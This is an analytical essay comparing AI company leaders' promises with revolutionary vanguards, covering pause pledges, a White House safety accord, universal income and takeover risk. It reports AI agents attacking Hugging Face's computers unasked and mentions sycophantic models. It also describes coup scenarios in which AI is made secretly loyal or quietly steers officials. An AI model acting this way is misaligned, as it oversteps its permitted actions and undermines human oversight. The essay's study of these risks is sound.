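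Amodei recognises much of this danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the actors most likely to use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies could use their products to brainwash huge numbers of users, and suggested that they publicly commit not to take steps such as stockpiling military hardware. He also wrote that those who gain most from AI should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, but he gave no comparable figure or date for giving up power.

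### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with them. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

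The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors. A month before the change, Amodei defended flexibility on different grounds, writing that Anthropic had repeatedly found it easy to draw lines that seemed important in advance and looked silly later. Some of its rules may well have been silly, but outsiders can check whether a company has kept a rigid rule, and can learn much less from a promise to use good judgement. The Soviet leadership also replaced a specific commitment with a vaguer one when it dropped its 1980 date for communism and wrote instead about a long stage of "developed socialism".

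Later in the year Amodei decided that the whole industry had to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computers at the software company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democracies would then agree to limit how fast AI progressed, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

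By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. That month, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for laws requiring such evaluators, along with audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable because he believed AI could be built safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

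This leaves Anthropic to judge when it has to stop. Outside evaluators help by checking and reporting what the company is doing, but Amodei's September plan does not make it their role to halt a project. In December, the blogger Zvi objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence so that it could set a good example, which encouraged others to race as well. He considered the example far below what was needed.

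### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also bring in an independent evaluator and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

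The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so companies can choose who examines them and how. It also adds no legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The signatories wrote that turning the steps into law might make sense as the technology evolved, but they set no date or criteria for doing so.

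In early October Trump created a group of senior officials to coordinate AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the group had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, which made its report due around the beginning of February 2027. In November Amodei asked Congress to pass legislation requiring some of what the companies had already volunteered to do.

The accord's four commitments on AI safety would help outsiders notice if a company lost control of a model, but they do not require the companies to share their profits or limit their influence.

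### An income for everyone

Musk told a US-Saudi investment forum in November 2025 that AI and robots would do almost all work and that everyone would receive a "universal high income" from the state. The economist Noreena Hertz likens this to the visions of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects "radical abundance", fairly distributed, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who suggests giving everyone access to powerful AI almost as an entitlement. Musk's promised income is supposed to come once machines do the work, but he has not committed his own companies to paying for it.

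In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman suggested an American Equity Fund that would pay every American adult an annual dividend, financed by an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies and private land. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei suggested that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He also mentioned accounts that would give everyone some capital. These are recommendations to lawmakers, since only governments can levy taxes, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot promise to carry them out.

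Hertz compares these visions with Marx's higher phase of communism. She thinks the resemblance is shallow because the owners would keep the means of production, in this case the chips, models and data centres. Under this arrangement, which she calls "socialism from above", everyone else would get an allowance.

Her description is slightly unfair to Altman. He wanted companies to pay the tax in shares, which the fund would distribute to citizens along with cash. If companies issued no other shares and the fund sold none, the tax would have transferred about 22 per cent of each company's ownership after ten years. That is a real transfer, though people who needed money could sell their shares, and Altman gave them no special power over how the companies were run.

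Hertz's main objection is that by the time governments adopt a large income scheme, a few families will own most of the wealth, and people in that position seldom volunteer to give it up. She compares this to asking Victorian mill owners to invent the welfare state. Britain did eventually get one, though few mill owners wanted it, after workers had won the vote, formed trade unions and served in two world wars. Her example therefore suggests that people can still get a share after wealth has become concentrated, as long as the owners and the government need them.

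Hertz also asks who will pay in countries that have no leading AI company. The people who most need the money might have the least leverage over the AI companies. For example, if a call centre in the Philippines closes because of American software, its former workers cannot vote for a higher tax in California. She proposes an international fund, funded by a levy on the largest AI companies, and admits it would be politically difficult.

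### Other comparisons with revolutionaries

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Amodei's 2024 essay with one that Altman published a few weeks earlier. It uses the term "vanguard vision", from science and technology studies, for a picture of the future that people gain authority to describe because they are building the technology. The term has no connection with Lenin's party.

Barkett finds that both men say they are not prophets and then make sweeping predictions. They present AGI as the next step in human history and acknowledge its risks within a hopeful story. They also imply, without advertising their companies, that the future depends on firms like theirs. He worries that they leave out other futures, such as one in which different institutions lead the work. Unlike a government, the companies have no formal duty to answer to voters for their visions.

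Like a vanguard party, AI developers base their authority on knowledge, but they mainly claim to understand a technology rather than other people's interests. Barkett examined only two essays and did not study whether readers accepted their claims. His evidence shows that rival executives described their role in similar ways, but it does not show that they would refuse to give up power.

*The Possessed Machines*, an anonymous essay that appeared online in January 2026, makes a harsher comparison, between AI researchers and the conspirators in Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*. Dostoevsky based the novel partly on a murder organised by Sergey Nechaev, an associate of Bakunin. Shigalyov, a theorist in the novel, starts from unlimited freedom and finds that his reasoning ends in unlimited despotism, with a tenth of humanity ruling the rest.

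The essay's example is a "pivotal act", an idea from the AI safety movement. A group with a safe and powerful AI would use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The group would begin by protecting humanity and end up controlling the technology everyone else depended on. This is a good criticism of the plan, but the fact that some people have discussed it does not show what AI companies intend. The author claims to have worked at a leading AI company, but the essay contains little that an outsider could not have known. According to a note on the website, an AI rewrote the text to hide its author's style, so the argument deserves no extra credit as insider testimony.

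### What people could still withhold

The most important question for the comparison is how much rulers and owners will need other people. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the fact that the economy cannot run without the population. He thinks the bargain behind democracy may fail if people lose that leverage. He also warns billionaires that if they do not support a good tax on extreme wealth, they will get a bad one designed by a mob, but this warning works only while they have reason to fear a mob.

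A simplified example with invented numbers shows how leverage might change. A ruler controls an economy that produces 100 units a year. People demand 30 of them and threaten to stop work if he refuses. He cares only about how much he keeps, and he knows everyone would strike.

| | Human work provides 60% of output | Human work provides 5% of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ruler keeps, if he shares 30 | 70 | 70 |
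| The ruler keeps, if he refuses and people stop work | 40 | 95 |

The ruler shares when human work provides 60 per cent of output, because he would lose twice as much in a strike as the people are asking for. If human work provides only 5 per cent, he refuses, and the people could get at most 5 units from him.

The threat of a strike is also weaker when people are badly organised. If the chance of a strike is only one in four, the ruler who depends on human work for 60 per cent of output can expect to lose 15 units by refusing to share 30, so he refuses. This is one reason rulers who depended heavily on workers still worked so hard to suppress independent unions.

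Growth makes the result less bleak. If AI makes the economy ten times larger, human work that provides 5 per cent of output is worth 50 units, more than the people originally demanded. Giving them 30 units would also take only 3 per cent of output. A ruler with even a little goodwill might give them that much without being threatened, but people would then depend on his goodwill lasting.

The share of output is only a rough measure of leverage. A few technicians who keep the electricity running at data centres could halt far more output than they produce, although they might use that power to bargain for themselves. People can also vote, riot or refuse to pay taxes. But 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, points out in *Extreme power concentration* that governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people produce more, pay more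 tax and are less likely to rebel. It says a government would lose much of this reason if AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue.

States that live on oil income face a similar situation. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments live on a kind of rent instead of taxing their citizens' work. Some provide generous services and subsidies, but few have let their citizens choose their rulers. Countries that had well-established elections before they found oil have generally kept them. This suggests that people should secure their political rights before their work loses its value, though the comparison is imperfect because oil states still rely on human soldiers, officials and workers, many of them foreign.

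### Soldiers and officials

Earlier rulers faced other pressures besides strikes. Communist governments in 1989 depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and some refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, but machines that replaced them could be made to obey one person.

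This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a military buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry because it fears a foreign rival. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should come first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that a human unit would have refused. A chief executive could also replace his company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Later generations could pass the loyalty on until one of them ran military equipment.

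Forethought's scenarios depend on far more capable machines than existed when its report appeared in early 2025, including robots that can do physical work. Militaries might also insist on careful tests. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Properly designed machines might even refuse illegal orders more reliably than human soldiers, who have obeyed many out of fear or ambition. But people would need a way to confirm that the machines would refuse, and to stop the ruler from changing them afterwards.

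Administrators limited rulers by working slowly, hiding information, or removing leaders who threatened their careers, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. A ruler with an AI administration would need far fewer human administrators. OpenAI's employees would not have been able to bring Altman back in 2023 if AI had already been doing their jobs.

But officials who owed their flats and incomes to their posts were also one reason temporary power lasted. An AI administrator would have no such stake, so a leader who sincerely wanted to hand over power might find it easier. A leader who wanted to keep power would also meet much less resistance, so the outcome would depend more on the leader's own choice.

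A takeover might also be hard to notice. 80,000 Hours describes an imaginary company whose AI systems advise the American government, draft most of the proposals, assess the options and control what officials see. The company gets the decisions it wants through small nudges, so it never has to seize power. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how officials could fail to recognize a threat, whereas the deputies who voted against Robespierre in 1794 knew who was threatening them.

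### Stagnation, foreign rivals and death

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How Progress Ends* (2025) that centralised control eventually leads to stagnation. Central officials can be good at catching up, because they know what to copy and can build it on a large scale. Developing new technology requires many people to try ideas independently, including ideas their superiors would reject. The Soviet Union fits this pattern fairly well, since it grew quickly while building steel mills and slowly once it needed to innovate.

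If Frey is right, an organisation that monopolised AI would make worse use of it than many competing organisations would, and people elsewhere would have time to overtake it. Very capable AI could weaken this argument by doing the exploring itself. A ruler could tell thousands of AI research teams to pursue different ideas and then compare the results. He would still have to allow discoveries that threatened his position, and he would need honest reports. Mao's officials sent him invented harvest figures, and Amodei notes that AI models can already be sycophantic. Frey's argument therefore looks stronger for politics and culture than for physics or engineering, where experiments can show that a ruler is wrong.

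Economic stagnation is also a slow and unreliable check on a ruler's power. Cuba's government has survived decades of poverty. A ruler with a long technological lead and an army of obedient machines could tolerate stagnation even longer.

Foreign rivals have sometimes pushed rulers to make concessions, as in Taiwan, whose leaders depended on American weapons. Rivals have also given rulers a reason to keep emergency powers. AI could strengthen or weaken this foreign pressure. If several countries remain close in AI development, each government can say that relaxing its emergency powers is too dangerous. If one country gets far ahead, its rulers need not fear foreign competition, and Forethought warns that a coup there could lead to control over the rest of the world.

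A promise to relax once the rivalry ends would be difficult to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre training a new AI looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The article also criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. It describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, cutting the trailing country's supply of chips does not end the race if that country is determined to catch up. The race ends when the trailing country comes to expect more harm from losing control of AI. Amodei could answer that a chip shortage gives others time to persuade that country of the danger.

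Death has been the most dependable limit on personal rule. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and their successors soon reversed some of their policies. Forethought argues that someone who seized power with AI might preserve it indefinitely by having AI systems continue to pursue the same goals. Medical progress might also let rulers live much longer.

The same ability could help a founder keep a promise. He might build a system that had to hand control to an elected body on a fixed date, whatever his successors wanted. The promise would be credible only if outsiders could inspect the system and nobody could retrain it before that date. But if nobody could retrain the system, its mistakes would also be hard to correct.

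### Which differences would last

The comparison with vanguard parties is weakest on how AI companies have behaved so far. The Bolsheviks closed an elected assembly and shot opponents, whereas AI companies sell services that customers can refuse, and people can criticise or sue them. In June 2026, Amodei called for the American government to have the power to block models that failed safety tests, including Anthropic's. Critics suspect that large companies want rules that will burden smaller competitors. They may be right about some proposals, but a government able to block a company's products would still have power over it.

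OpenAI changed its plans and kept its non-profit in control partly because the attorneys general of two states could have taken it to court. Courts could still provide this protection when AI is very capable if the people and machines that enforce their orders remain independent of those who receive them. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. Without some such rule, a president might be able to defy a court order because he commands the only force capable of enforcing it.

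Voters can replace a government through elections, and the new government can tax or regulate AI companies. 80,000 Hours warns that elections could become too slow. If AI transforms the economy in two years, voters who choose a legislature every four may not get a say until after the main decisions. They might also rely for information on AI systems from the companies they are supposed to control. Voting would still be worthwhile, but it would protect people better if lawmakers set limits before the fastest changes began.

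Altman's argument for removing OpenAI's profit cap depends on competition between firms, which currently keeps prices down and lets customers leave. That competition could disappear if one company's AI became good enough at research to improve itself too fast for competitors to catch up. It could also last. 80,000 Hours points out that such rapid self-improvement might never happen or might soon slow down, and that cheaper methods could allow more companies to build leading models. Nobody has shown which is more likely, so relying on competition alone seems unwise.

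The benefits of AI are also much less hypothetical than the communism that Khrushchev promised for 1980. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI to write, program or ask about an illness, many without paying. The companies need users to earn income and attract investors, which gives users some leverage. Users would have less if a company could earn most of its money from governments and other AI firms. Companies can also withdraw a product or keep the best version for themselves, as some already have with certain models.

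AI also offers a more plausible route to abundance than the 1961 Programme did. Soviet planners expected roughly the same number of workers to produce several times as much in a very wasteful economy. If machines could do most work, including building more machines, the number of workers would no longer limit production. Amodei suggests that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible. At 15 per cent, an economy would grow about fourfold in ten years and sixteenfold in twenty.

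Growth of that size would make it cheap to give everyone a good flat, medical care and decent food. It would not end disputes over land in popular cities or command of the army, because factories cannot produce more of either. A government or company could give everyone a comfortable life and still have strong reasons not to let them vote it out of power.
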